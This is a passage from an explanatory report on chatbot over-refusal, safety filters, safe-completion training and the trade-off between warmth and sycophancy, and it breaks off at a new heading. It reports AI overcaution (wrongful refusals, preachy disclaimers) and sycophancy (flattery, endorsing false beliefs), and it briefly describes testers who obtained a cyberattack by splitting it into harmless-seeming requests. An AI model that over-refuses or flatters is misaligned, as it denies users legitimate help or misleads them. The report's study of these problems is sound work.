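Better detection of harmful requests barely changes the share of refusals that are wrong, which would still be 91% if the model caught every harmful request. Cutting the false refusal rate to 0.1% would lower that share to 51%, and cutting the rate to 0.01% would lower it to about 10%.

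The share of refusals that are wrong also depends on how common harmful requests are. If one request in ten were harmful, the original model would correctly refuse 95,000 requests and wrongly refuse 9,000, so only 9% of its refusals would be wrong.

A refusal policy can be sensible even when most of the requests it refuses are harmless. In the first example, the model refuses about 10.5 harmless requests for each harmful one it stops. That is worthwhile if answering a harmful request does more than 10.5 times as much damage as refusing a harmless one. The damage is easily that large for help with a weapon of mass destruction, but probably not for help with a tasteless joke. The comparison should count only the damage that a refusal prevents, which is small if the user can find the same information in a library.

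### Over-refusal in current models

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) gives both error rates for several models. Anthropic tested single requests across 16 policy areas and seven languages, first with no system prompt and then with the one from its consumer app, claude.ai. It switched off the separate misuse filters it uses in production.

| Model | Harmful requests handled safely, no prompt → claude.ai | Harmless requests refused, no prompt → claude.ai |
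|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 94.67% → 99.53% | 0% → 0.34% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.34% → 98.54% | 0.09% → 0.47% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.67% → 99.20% | 0.59% → 1.54% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 96.94% → 99.54% | 0.01% → 0.59% |

The system prompt made all four models safer, but it also made them refuse more harmless requests. The tradeoff looks favorable for Fable 5.1, for which the prompt prevents about 49 harmful answers per 1,000 harmful requests and adds between three and four refusals per 1,000 harmless ones.

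These rates can't be used directly in the base-rate calculation, because the harmless requests Anthropic chose were on sensitive subjects. Suppose one in 20 harmless requests is that sensitive and the model never refuses the others. Out of a million requests, 1,000 of them harmful, Fable 5.1 on claude.ai would correctly refuse about 995 and wrongly refuse about 170, so about 15% of its refusals would be wrong. If every harmless request were that sensitive, 77% of its refusals would be wrong.

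Results in biology vary far more. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models 141 requests for help with computational protein design, five times each. The requests came in sets of three that shared a task but had different targets: an ordinary human protein, a target from a dangerous or high-priority pathogen, and one on a list of the most tightly controlled organisms and toxins. Refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%.

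Weidener and colleagues also used Youden's J, here the refusal rate on the riskiest requests minus the rate on the benign ones, because a refusal rate alone doesn't show whether a model refuses the right requests. A model that refuses everything or nothing scores 0. Grok 4.20 had the highest J, at 0.787, but ranked only seventh by refusal rate. Claude Opus 4.7's J was 65% below that of earlier versions, with no improvement in detecting the riskiest requests, which suggests that it refused more of the benign ones. Nine of 18 models often hedged but still helped with the riskiest requests, which a count of refusals doesn't show.

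J is limited by its risk tiers, which come from official lists of organisms and toxins. For example, a protein that binds to a toxin may be the start of an antidote, even though the toxin is on a list. A high J therefore means that a model's refusals follow the lists, which isn't quite the same as refusing the dangerous requests.

In tests by Weidener and colleagues, the odds of refusal were about 21 times as high for Anthropic's models as for other companies' models, although the estimate is uncertain (5.7 to 78 when the analysis allows for the small number of models). Anthropic's system card reports near-zero refusal rates, but it covers different Claude versions and subjects, and Weidener and colleagues measured the whole service that customers use, including any filters. They think the filters are the more likely cause, because 99.8% of the Claude refusals fell under a single reason code.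 Rewording the system prompt also changed Claude's refusal rate by at most 6.7 percentage points, compared with 27 to 87 points for the other models they tried.

Refusals are more disruptive when a model runs a chain of tasks, because an automated pipeline stops at the first refusal, while a researcher who gets a vague answer in a chat can ask again. Weidener and colleagues cite a test of automated protein design in which three of six leading models refused every task.

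### Rewarding the safest useful answer

Refusal training teaches a model to treat each request as safe or unsafe, so a small difference in wording can determine whether it answers. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, an OpenAI paper (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025), gives an example. Two prompts asked for the same technical details about igniting fireworks material, but one sounded slightly more suspicious. OpenAI's o3, which had refusal training, answered the neutral prompt in full and refused the other in one sentence.

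Their alternative is the safe completion, an answer that gives as much help as is safe. It judges the model's output, where refusal training judges the user's apparent intent. OpenAI used the method in GPT-5. Training has two stages:

1. In fine-tuning, a reasoning model reads the relevant safety policy and writes example responses. It chooses between a direct answer, a general answer without operational detail, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests alternatives. The developers remove the policy from the prompt before training on these examples, so the new model learns to recall it.
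2. In reinforcement learning, one reward model scores the answer's safety, s, and another scores its helpfulness, h, both from 0 to 1. The total reward is r = h · s.

The helpfulness score covers direct help with the task and indirect help, such as a clear explanation of a refusal and a useful alternative. The table, with invented scores, shows how the reward would work for a borderline request.

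| Answer | h | s | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full operational detail | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| General answer with one questionable detail | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| General answer with safe alternatives | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| One-sentence refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |

Multiplying the scores prevents helpfulness from making up for a seriously unsafe answer. If the developers added the scores instead, full operational detail would earn 1.0 and the one-sentence refusal 1.1, nearly the same. But multiplying also gives a questionable answer more than four times the reward of the one-sentence refusal, so a model that can't find a good safe answer may learn to give a slightly unsafe one.

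OpenAI also changed the policy behind the safety score. Under the old policy, the model was supposed to refuse requests for advice or instructions for wrongdoing. Under the new one, the decision depends on whether the answer would make harm meaningfully easier, so the model may describe common methods of car theft in broad terms. It should still refuse if the user states an intent to cause harm.

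Yuan and colleagues tested the method by comparing two pairs of models. The first pair was o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, which differ in many respects. The second was a controlled comparison between two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. An AI model graded both versions' responses to about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. The version trained for safe completion was safer on requests with unclear intent and about equally safe on the rest. On a four-point helpfulness scale, its safe answers to malicious prompts scored more than a point higher than the other version's, and its safe answers to other prompts scored slightly higher.

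People who had not seen OpenAI's policy then compared answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behavior.

| Measure | Controlled: refusal training | Controlled: safe completions | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers rated safe | 87% | 90% | 85% | 90% |
| Comparisons won on helpfulness | 30% | 53% | 32% | 56% |

GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers were also less harmful than o3's. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, 14.7% of its unsafe answers carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

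The controlled comparison is good evidence that safe-completion training works better than plain refusal training, but the helpfulness gains probably overstate the benefit to users. The AI grader's scale gives a bare refusal one point and safety advice two, so it rewards the behavior this method trains. Safe completions are also longer than one-sentence refusals, and human raters tend to prefer longer answers. The largest gain was on malicious prompts, where helpfulness matters least, although the grader labeled some arguably ambiguous prompts as malicious.

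Safety also fell slightly on malicious prompts about illicit acts, which Yuan and colleagues think involved less serious harm. The reward table would predict this kind of failure. Anthropic describes a similar problem in Fable 5.1, though it does not say that it trained the model this way. When asked about illegal drugs, the model tended to refuse the explicit question and then give related practical detail while trying to reduce harm.

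Scoring one answer at a time can also miss a user who collects harmless answers and combines them elsewhere. Outside testers trying to get working cyberattacks from Fable 5.1 split tasks into requests that were acceptable on their own. They obtained a working attack in four sessions, each time with a second model supplying the critical steps.

OpenAI's earlier rule-based rewards split a safety policy into clauses and score each one, which gives developers finer control than a single safety score. *ALTSTEER* (2026) steers the model towards more explanatory and constructive refusals without changing which requests it refuses. This makes refusals more useful, but the model still refuses any harmless requests it refused before.

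### Filters outside the model

A well-trained model can still appear to over-refuse if a separate filter blocks the request. These filters, usually small classifiers, check requests or answers for misuse and can stop an exchange. For example, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. Fable 5.1 blocks some high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity that vetted users can do with Mythos 5.1.

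Filters can also distort measurements of ability. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes outside tests of Claude Fable 5. In one set, the service passed about 8% of tasks, mostly science questions, to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Another tester, Vals AI, reported that Fable 5 refused nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions. It published one set of scores that included the older model's answers and another that counted every refusal as a failure, so neither set measures Fable 5's own ability on the blocked questions.

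Companies can change a filter much faster than they can retrain a model. In August 2026, Anthropic cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*. The company continued to block dual-use work in fields such as virology and toxicology. Fable 5.1's filters block less defensive security work than Fable 5's did, but more than Opus 5's. Anthropic says it chose a wide safety margin because the new model is better at cyberattacks.

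OpenAI made a similar choice with GPT-5.6 Sol, whose cybersecurity filters block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on previous models. OpenAI acknowledges that this inconveniences harmless users and lets them retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model. They get an answer, but it may be worse, and users who don't notice the switch may conclude that the main model has become less capable.

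### Disclaimers, preambles and guesses about feelings

Chatbots can be cautious without refusing, and ChatGPT is a recent example. In March 2026, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026) announced a replacement for GPT-5.2 Instant, then the most-used ChatGPT model. Users had complained that the older model refused safe questions, sounded preachy and made unwarranted assumptions about their intentions or emotions. OpenAI illustrated the changes with pairs of answers.

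One user asked for help with trajectory calculations for very long-distance archery. GPT-5.2 Instant agreed to help with the physics but first explained at length that it couldn't help anyone hit a real target. It then gave the standard range formula, offered to continue if the question was for a story or a simulation, and asked which it was. GPT-5.3 Instant asked about the bow, arrow and wind, gave the same formula and worked through an example. Both models could supply the physics, but the older one added warnings and withheld the practical application.

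GPT-5.2's reply gives a reason for the limit and lists permitted alternatives, as safe-completion training rewards it for doing. OpenAI doesn't say that this training caused the preamble, but a reward for well-explained refusals could plausibly encourage one. If it did, the training replaced a short refusal with a long one, even though the question didn't call for a refusal.

Another user asked why they couldn't find love in San Francisco. GPT-5.2 Instant began by assuring them that they weren't broken, although they hadn't suggested they were. GPT-5.3 Instant's answer, which OpenAI presents as free of this habit, still has some of it. It drops the opening line, but tells the user under a separate heading that they might not be the problem and closes by saying that their situation is not a personal failure.

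Ordinary ratings may do little to remove habits such as needless warnings. Caution phrases barely affected scores in the PRISM data, so a reward model fitted to those ratings would learn little or no penalty for needless warnings, and developers have to target them deliberately.

The change in manner came with mixed safety results. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) reports that the new model did worse on average than GPT-5.2 Instant at avoiding disallowed content, though better than GPT-5.1 Instant. It got clearly worse on sexual content and self-harm. OpenAI saw no increase in bad responses about self-harm when it tried the model with real users, and was still investigating the difference at launch. The tests use deliberately difficult conversations, and the models may differ in other ways, so the results don't prove that removing caveats made the model less safe.

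Results on health questions show that a model can drop defensive caveats and still hedge where it should. On HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations, GPT-5.3 Instant was 4.0 percentage points better at hedging when nobody could resolve the uncertainty, but 10.1 points worse at asking for context before referring someone to a doctor. Its overall score fell from 55.4% to 54.1%. Its answers were no shorter, although an analyst quoted in SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI makes ChatGPT feel less ‘cringe’ with GPT-5.3 Instant update* (2026) had expected shorter answers to save OpenAI money.

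Claude users made similar complaints a few months later. In *I used to love Claude*, Grush (2026), a technology journalist, describes asking Claude Sonnet 5 to help with a story in which aliens produce documents that cast doubt on religious history. Claude refused, even after Grush explained that the story was fiction. When Grush entered the same prompts in a new conversation, Claude complied. In a poll of 168 readers, 36% said Claude had become too preachy and pushed back too hard, 14% had run into this once or twice, and 39% had had no problems. Readers chose whether to vote, so the poll can't show how common the problem was.

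Anthropic's own tests partly support the complaint. Sonnet 5 had the highest over-refusal rate in the system card's table, at 1.54% on claude.ai. In Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, it refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused legitimate ones more often. It also tended to raise concerns about a user's goal earlier in a conversation. Anthropic considers this an improvement, but it may not be one for a novelist.

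Even a low rate of wrong refusals can produce many complaints. If each sensitive request has a 1.54% chance of being wrongly refused, and the chances are independent, someone who makes 50 such requests has a 54% chance of at least one wrong refusal. Randomness can also explain why the same prompts failed once and then worked, since a chatbot samples its answers and may refuse a borderline request one time and answer it the next. Grush suspects that Anthropic tightened its safeguards under government pressure after it had to withdraw Fable 5, but offers no direct evidence for this.

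### Developers' choices and hidden intent

Lambert argues that the notorious refusals of 2023 came from an overly cautious period of development and don't show a limit of RLHF. The XSTest results support this. GPT-4 and Llama 2 were both trained with RLHF, yet GPT-4 fully refused 6.4% of safe questions and Llama 2 fully refused 38%. Most of Llama 2's full refusals disappeared when its system prompt was removed. Telling someone where to find a can of coke is harmless whatever they intend, so a model that refuses has misread the question.

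A developer's choice of safety measurement can also encourage over-refusal. According to *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's Gemini 2.0 models were much safer than their predecessors but refused a wide variety of harmless requests. Google trained Gemini 2.5 to refuse less, which lowered its automated safety scores. Staff who read the flagged answers found that the losses came overwhelmingly from false alarms or minor violations. A team that released only models with higher automated scores would have kept the over-refusal.

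The opposing view is that some trade-off is unavoidable because a model can't see a user's intent. Suppose 1,000 people send the same question about how a pathogen spreads, and one of them means harm. The model receives identical text each time, so it is no more likely to refuse the dangerous user than any of the other 999. Youden's J, the refusal rate for harmful users minus the rate for harmless ones, is therefore zero for that question, and no training on the text can raise it. The developer can only choose between refusing harmless users and answering the dangerous one.

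Several results fit this argument. Claude's system prompt raised both safety and over-refusal in all four models. Weidener and colleagues cite OR-Bench, a set of 80,000 prompts on which the safer of 32 models tended to over-refuse more. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that those models had become less resistant to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around safety training, and that OpenAI then adjusted their refusal boundaries for high-risk requests.

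Further training can reduce both unsafe answers and needless refusals, even when a model currently trades one for the other. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra handled unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and also refused fewer harmless ones. Training on rationales reduced false refusals without a consistent loss of safety. Developers can keep improving on both measures as long as the text contains clues that the model has missed. Lambert is therefore right about refusals triggered by a single word, but hidden intent explains much of the difficulty with dual-use biology and cybersecurity. Even in those fields, the developer decides how many honest users to turn away for each dangerous one.

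When the text contains no more clues, a developer can have the model give a partial answer, as with safe completions, or use information about the person asking. Anthropic gives vetted users looser safeguards. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from users flagged as potentially high-risk. If one in ten requests from flagged users is harmful, 9% of the refusals they get from the model in the base-rate example would be wrong, compared with 91% when only one request in 1,000 is harmful. But honest users get a more cautious model than everyone else if they can't get vetted or the company flags them by mistake.

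## Setting warmth without rewarding agreement

Complaints that a chatbot is preachy or presumptuous are partly about its tone, which is hard to change on its own. Warmth is the friendliness and goodwill that a reader infers from an answer. Sycophancy is agreeing with or flattering the user at the cost of accuracy. A model can have one without the other, for example by kindly telling a worried user that a home remedy won't work. But raters tend to reward both, as in PRISM-X, so training for one can also produce the other.

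Agreement can rise even if training rewards only warmth. Suppose that users state a false belief and that 20% of the reference model's replies are warm. Of the warm replies, 40% endorse the belief, compared with 10% of the others. The developer adds a bonus of 0.36 points for warmth, with a β of 0.1, and the replies otherwise score the same. At the optimum, about 90% of replies are warm. The bonus is the same whether a warm reply endorses the belief or corrects it, so 40% of warm replies still endorse it, and the share of all replies that do so rises from 16% to about 37%.

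- Before training, the model endorses the false belief in 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 16% of replies.
- After training, it does so in 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 37% of replies.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI ran into this problem with an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, which it finished releasing on April 25, 2025. The company had hoped to make the model's personality more intuitive, but the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and published two explanations. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and too little on how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

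The second, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), gives more detail. The update combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial by itself. One change was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward, which had held sycophancy in check, and that the thumbs data probably favored agreeable answers. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though the company had no evidence that it did so broadly.

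A modest change in how rewards are weighted can reverse what training favors. Suppose that flattery lowers an answer's score by one point on the main reward but raises it by two points on the thumbs reward. With 20% of the weight on thumbs, flattery lowers the combined score by 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 points. With 40%, it raises the combined score by 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points, so training makes flattery more common. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not report a version of the update trained without the thumbs reward, so nobody outside the company can tell how much that reward contributed.

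Before the release, offline tests of the model's behavior generally looked good, and the small share of users who were given the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, and the release process didn't test for it. OpenAI weighed the testers' impressions against the favorable test results and released the model because users had liked it.

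The A/B test was a poor check for this fault. It relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, and a model trained partly to earn thumbs-up should earn more of them whether it has become more useful or just more flattering. Users may even give good ratings to conversations that go badly wrong. The Decoder's *"Daddy", "Master", "Guru"* describes an Anthropic analysis of 1.5 million Claude conversations. In rare cases the chatbot undermined people's ability to make their own decisions, and those people at first rated the conversations positively.

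By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that the model's behavior was a problem. That night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI then committed to blocking future launches over personality or honesty problems, even if the only evidence is testers' judgment and the A/B results look good. It also began adding sycophancy tests, planned to let volunteers test some releases early, and promised to announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

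### Training models to be warm

The GPT-4o update changed several things at once, so we can't tell from it what warmth does by itself. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) of the Oxford Internet Institute tried to isolate that effect in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They expected warmth to reduce accuracy because people often soften hard truths to protect a relationship, and language models learn from what people write.

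Researchers took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT, containing 3,667 replies, and had GPT-4o rewrite each reply to be warmer without changing its meaning or facts. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral Small, Qwen 2.5 32B, Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o on the rewritten replies, without using preference training. After two passes through the data, the models' answers scored much higher for warmth on an automatic measure, and human raters also found them warmer than the original models' answers.

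The original and warm versions of each model then answered the same questions in free text. Each task had 500 questions, except the one on disinformation, which had 125.

| Task | Subject | Rise in error rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | Medical knowledge | 8.6 |
| TruthfulQA | Common misconceptions | 8.4 |
| MASK Disinformation | Conspiracy theories | 5.4 |
| TriviaQA | General facts | 4.9 |

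The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%. After adjusting for differences between tasks and models, Ibrahim and colleagues estimate that error rates rose by an average of 7.43 percentage points. Their abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which is higher than the average rise for any task.

The gap in error rates between the warm and original models depended on what else the user wrote. When the user expressed sadness along with the question, the gap grew from 7.43 points to 11.9. It shrank to 5.24 points when the user expressed admiration for the model or deferred to it, and anger and happiness made no significant difference. When users stated a false belief, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals'. Adding an emotional statement to the false belief raised the gap to 12.1 points. The warm models therefore made the most extra errors when users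 were upset and mistaken, which is when a kind correction would be most useful.

The warm models did about as well as the originals on GSM8K's mathematics problems and MMLU's multiple-choice questions, except that Llama 8B lost 8.6 points on MMLU. They also refused harmful requests at similar rates. A developer who checked only standard benchmarks and refusals would have seen little reason to hold back four of the five models.

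Ibrahim and colleagues also tested other explanations for the rise in errors. The warm models wrote shorter answers, averaging 734 characters compared with 877, but their error rate still rose by 6.99 points after controlling for length. The researchers also fine-tuned Qwen 32B, Llama 70B and GPT-4o on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. The cold models' error rates changed by anywhere from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall. Using a system prompt to ask the original models to be warm also reduced accuracy, though less consistently than fine-tuning.

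### Whether warmth caused the errors

The cold models show that fine-tuning on these conversations doesn't have to cause errors. But cold rewriting also makes the replies more direct and concise, which could have helped accuracy. Training on the unaltered replies would be a more neutral control.

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, ran that control. They built a larger set of 15,870 conversations from the same public source and fine-tuned three small open models on the original replies and, separately, on warm rewrites. Averaging their results across the three models gives these changes in accuracy, in percentage points:

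| Test | After training on original replies | After training on warm replies |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | −7.0 | −5.7 |
| TriviaQA | −7.0 | −6.7 |
| MedQA | −5.0 | −5.3 |

Training on ordinary replies did about as much damage as training on warm ones. Shi and colleagues conclude that the main cause is the mismatch between long chat conversations and short factual tests, and that warmth has a smaller effect that depends on the task.

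Their result is a good reason to doubt that warmth explains the whole 7.43-point rise, particularly in small models, but it doesn't overturn the Oxford findings. Shi and colleagues used models of about 8 billion parameters, while the cold control covered much larger ones. They also ran TruthfulQA and MedQA as multiple-choice tests, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues found that most warm models kept their multiple-choice scores and lost accuracy in free text. General forgetting doesn't readily explain why warm models did worse when the user was sad. An experiment with large models, free-text answers and both controls would settle more of the question.

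Researchers also disagree about which training stage makes models sycophantic. They usually blame preference training, since raters like agreement. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran three tests on three open model families after each stage, recording how often a model abandoned a correct answer under pushback, echoed the user's opinions, or protected the user's self-image when giving advice. After fine-tuning, every model's score was already at least 92% of its score after preference training. Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. In one family, OLMo 3, echoing of opinions rose more during later training on checked answers, from 81.8% to 93.5%.

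These results don't rule out the thumbs reward as a cause of the GPT-4o update's sycophancy, because none of the three recipes included a similar reward. Fine-tuning examples also often come from chatbots that have had preference training, so a new model can learn raters' preference for agreement from them. Developers therefore need to check the fine-tuning examples as well as the comparisons for this bias.

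### GPT-5 and the demand for warmth

OpenAI faced the opposite complaint when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. Notebookcheck reported that many long-time users found it colder and more mechanical than GPT-4o, even if it was technically strong. According to the programmer and blogger Willison (2025), OpenAI had also removed the older models from each ChatGPT account as soon as it got GPT-5, with no notice period. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon promised to bring GPT-4o back for Plus subscribers, and by August 12 all paid users could choose it again.

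Some of the anger had nothing to do with tone. ChatGPT now used a router to send each prompt to one of several versions of GPT-5, and VentureBeat reported that a key part of the router had stopped working for part of a day. In a post that Willison reproduced, Altman said that GPT-5 "seemed way dumber" as a result. Affected users may have gotten a weaker model than their question needed.

Other users missed GPT-4o itself. Goldman (2025), in *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*, described people mourning models that had served as therapists, friends and romantic partners. Someone that attached to a model could be unhappy with a replacement that was just as warm. Each cause needed a different remedy. OpenAI could repair the router within a day and bring back GPT-4o, but it still had to make its new model warmer. Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT users revolt over GPT-5 release*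 reported that the company was working on a warmer GPT-5 without GPT-4o's sycophancy. No published count shows how many complaints had each cause.

OpenAI's *GPT‑5.1* (2025) describes GPT-5.1 Instant, released on November 12, 2025, as warmer by default and more conversational, and shows answers from the old and new models side by side. In one example, a user had spilled coffee before a meeting and asked whether everyone thought they were an idiot. GPT-5 said that most people probably didn't, and explained that we overestimate how much others notice our mishaps. GPT-5.1 Thinking said flatly that they didn't, and added that anyone who noticed probably respected the user for carrying on.

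The newer reply may well be more comforting, but the model had no evidence of what the user's colleagues thought. GPT-5 had given a fair estimate with a reason, and the warmer model stated it as certain. One example can't show how often this happens, but it does show that a change of tone can alter what an answer claims, even when the company presents the change as an improvement in style. OpenAI later had to correct a related fault by training GPT-5.3 Instant to make fewer unwarranted assumptions about users' feelings.

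### What users gain from warmth and what it can hide

When someone is grieving, frightened or ashamed, warmth is valuable in itself, and a correct answer that ignores their distress is worse than one that acknowledges it. Warmth may also affect whether people keep using a chatbot. Axios' *OpenAI says ChatGPT is now smarter, warmer* (2025) notes that users had formed strong attachments to ChatGPT's personality and openly rebelled when it changed.

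A friendly error may be harder to spot. The Oxford Internet Institute's (2026) summary of the Oxford experiment gives the example of a question about whether coughing can stop a heart attack. Most models identify this as a hoax, but a warm model's answer might call coughing "an interesting response" and add that it can sometimes provide relief. A reader could take this as friendly curiosity and absorb the false medical claim without noticing it. But Ibrahim and colleagues counted the models' mistakes and did not test whether people notice fewer of them in warm answers, so this part of the case against warmth still rests mostly on plausible reasoning.

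People can also benefit from advice that favors their initial view. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 participants decisions drawn from 30 tasks, such as dividing money or forecasting a stock market. Participants first said which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the decision with a chatbot. The chatbot made 63% more arguments for the participant's leaning than against it. Even so, it brought people who had leaned in opposite directions closer together by 0.22 standard deviations. It also improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations on tasks with a correct answer.

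Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people expect some flattery and discount it while still learning from the facts and counterarguments. People who used AI less often moved less from their initial leaning, which fits the idea that users need experience to discount flattery. A more sycophantic version of the chatbot brought opposing groups together less, and participants found it less useful and less enjoyable. Companies may therefore have some commercial reason to limit flattery, since too much could lose them users. But the participants were choosing an investment in an experiment, and someone who is upset and wants to hear that their partner is to blame may respond differently.

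### Whether sycophancy has fallen

Newer models show little sycophancy on the simplest tests, but it has not declined steadily on harder ones. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), an evaluation of four recent models, reports scores on established sycophancy probes so close to zero that the probes could no longer separate the models. Yet one of the models accepted the poster's framing half the time when tested on ten posts from people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. The sample is tiny, but the result suggests that developers have reduced plain agreement with false statements more than subtler forms of sycophancy.

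Comparisons of sycophancy over time are mixed. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of three generations of Google's Gemini models, reports average sycophancy scores of 1.43 for Gemini 2.0, 1.83 for 2.5 and 1.48 for 3.0, where higher is worse. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their experiment to 102 other models from 17 companies. On average, these models were about as sycophantic as the experiment's standard chatbot, with no upward trend over time.

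Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) covers about 38,000 conversations from March and April 2026 in which users wanted advice about their own lives. An automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of them, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. The rate was 18% when the user pushed back and 9% when they didn't. Claude Opus 4.7 showed half as much sycophancy about relationships as Opus 4.6 in a test where each model continued real conversations in which earlier versions had been sycophantic. Anthropic had added training data to reduce sycophancy, but it cautions that much else changed between the two models.

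Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, tested eight current models in longer conversations. A simulated user sends five messages, adapting to each reply. An AI judge then scores the model on sycophancy and, separately, on how well it responds to the user's feelings and choices, so that a model gets no credit for avoiding flattery by being cold. With a standard system prompt, the models failed on sycophancy in 26% to 64% of the scenarios meant to test it. These rates are much higher than Anthropic's, partly because the scenarios are designed to provoke sycophancy.

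Pulipaka and colleagues also tried a prompt that put accuracy first. For four of the models, they also tried a balanced prompt that asked for both firmness and proportionate warmth. The table shows the failure rates for two of the models.

| Model and system prompt | Sycophancy | Poor response to feelings or choices |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, standard | 64.4% | 5.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, accuracy first | 7.4% | 41.8% |
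| Gemini 3.8 Flash, balanced | 24.9% | 0.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra, standard | 27.4% | 0.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra, accuracy first | 3.1% | 15.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra, balanced | 8.2% | 0.9% or less |

The accuracy prompt made models much less sycophantic, but they often ignored or misrepresented what the user had told them. A test of sycophancy alone would have shown only the improvement. The balanced prompt avoided most of the coldness and still removed more than half of the sycophancy in these two models. Pulipaka and colleagues tuned that prompt against their own scoring rules, so it may do worse on other conversations.

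### Ways to set the tone

The simplest choice, and the easiest to test, is one default tone for everyone. But after the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI acknowledged that no single default could suit the 500 million people then using ChatGPT each week.

A chatbot's default warmth can vary with the subject. Shi and colleagues found that telling GPT-4o-mini to be warm in every reply lowered its TriviaQA accuracy from 73.2% to 62.0%. Of the eight prompts they tried, one that asked for warmth on emotional matters and directness on factual ones gave the best TriviaQA score. But the model still sided with the user at least 89% of the time under every prompt. Fine-tuning with a different tone for each subject did a little better against sycophancy. It raised a Llama model's share of non-sycophantic answers from 3.7% to 9.6%, but the model's coding score fell from 43% to 32%.

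Selectable personalities let users choose how warm a chatbot is. With GPT-5.1, ChatGPT offered eight: Default, Professional, Friendly, Candid, Quirky, Efficient, Nerdy and Cynical. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.1 model gets a personality makeover and superior reasoning skills* (2025) quotes Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, as saying that the model has the same capabilities whichever one a user selects. Even if that is true, the Oxford and GPT-4o-mini results show that an instruction about warmth can change how often a model answers correctly. A developer should therefore test every personality for accuracy and sycophancy, which multiplies the work by eight. Training for one personality can also affect the others, as when the creature words from "Nerdy" spread to them.

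OpenAI began testing settings that let each user adjust how warm and concise ChatGPT's answers are and how often it uses emojis. Explicit settings are safer than training on each user's approval, because a user who asks for a friendly tone hasn't asked for agreement. A system that learns from thumbs-up could learn to agree more with a user who likes being told they are right. It would also have little data from each user, as PRISM-X showed when its personalized model did only slightly better than the pooled one.

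These options all control how much warmth a user gets. To keep warmth from increasing agreement, a developer also has to reward accuracy. In the one trial Shi and colleagues ran of reinforcement learning for empathy, the model became more empathetic but less honest and worse at recalling facts. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as replies from skilled therapists, or rewarding warmth and accuracy together. A developer could score the two separately and multiply the scores, as OpenAI does with helpfulness and safety in safe completions, so that a kind but false answer scores zero.

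Multiplying the scores works only if the accuracy score is reliable, and many personal questions, such as who was right in a quarrel, have no answer to check. A grader can still check whether the reply claims more than the user's one-sided account supports, and whether the model changed its view because of new evidence or just because the user insisted. Anthropic used a version of this for Opus 4.7. It built artificial relationship conversations around the ways users push back, had Claude write two replies to each, and had another copy of Claude grade them against the constitution.

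A grader of this kind has blind spots, and a model trained on its scores will learn to exploit them. Pulipaka and colleagues ask developers not to use their test as a reward or a data filter, because a model could learn to satisfy the judge's reading of ten rules while still flattering people in ways the rules don't cover. A developer who rewards honest warmth therefore needs a second test that isn't used in training, with different conversations and a different judge.

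## Testing style and ability separately

A developer who has trained a chatbot for style needs to know whether its answers have also become more or less correct. Benchmarks with checkable answers, blind votes and AI judges can produce different results for the same model, because style affects some of these tests more than others.

### What each kind of test measures

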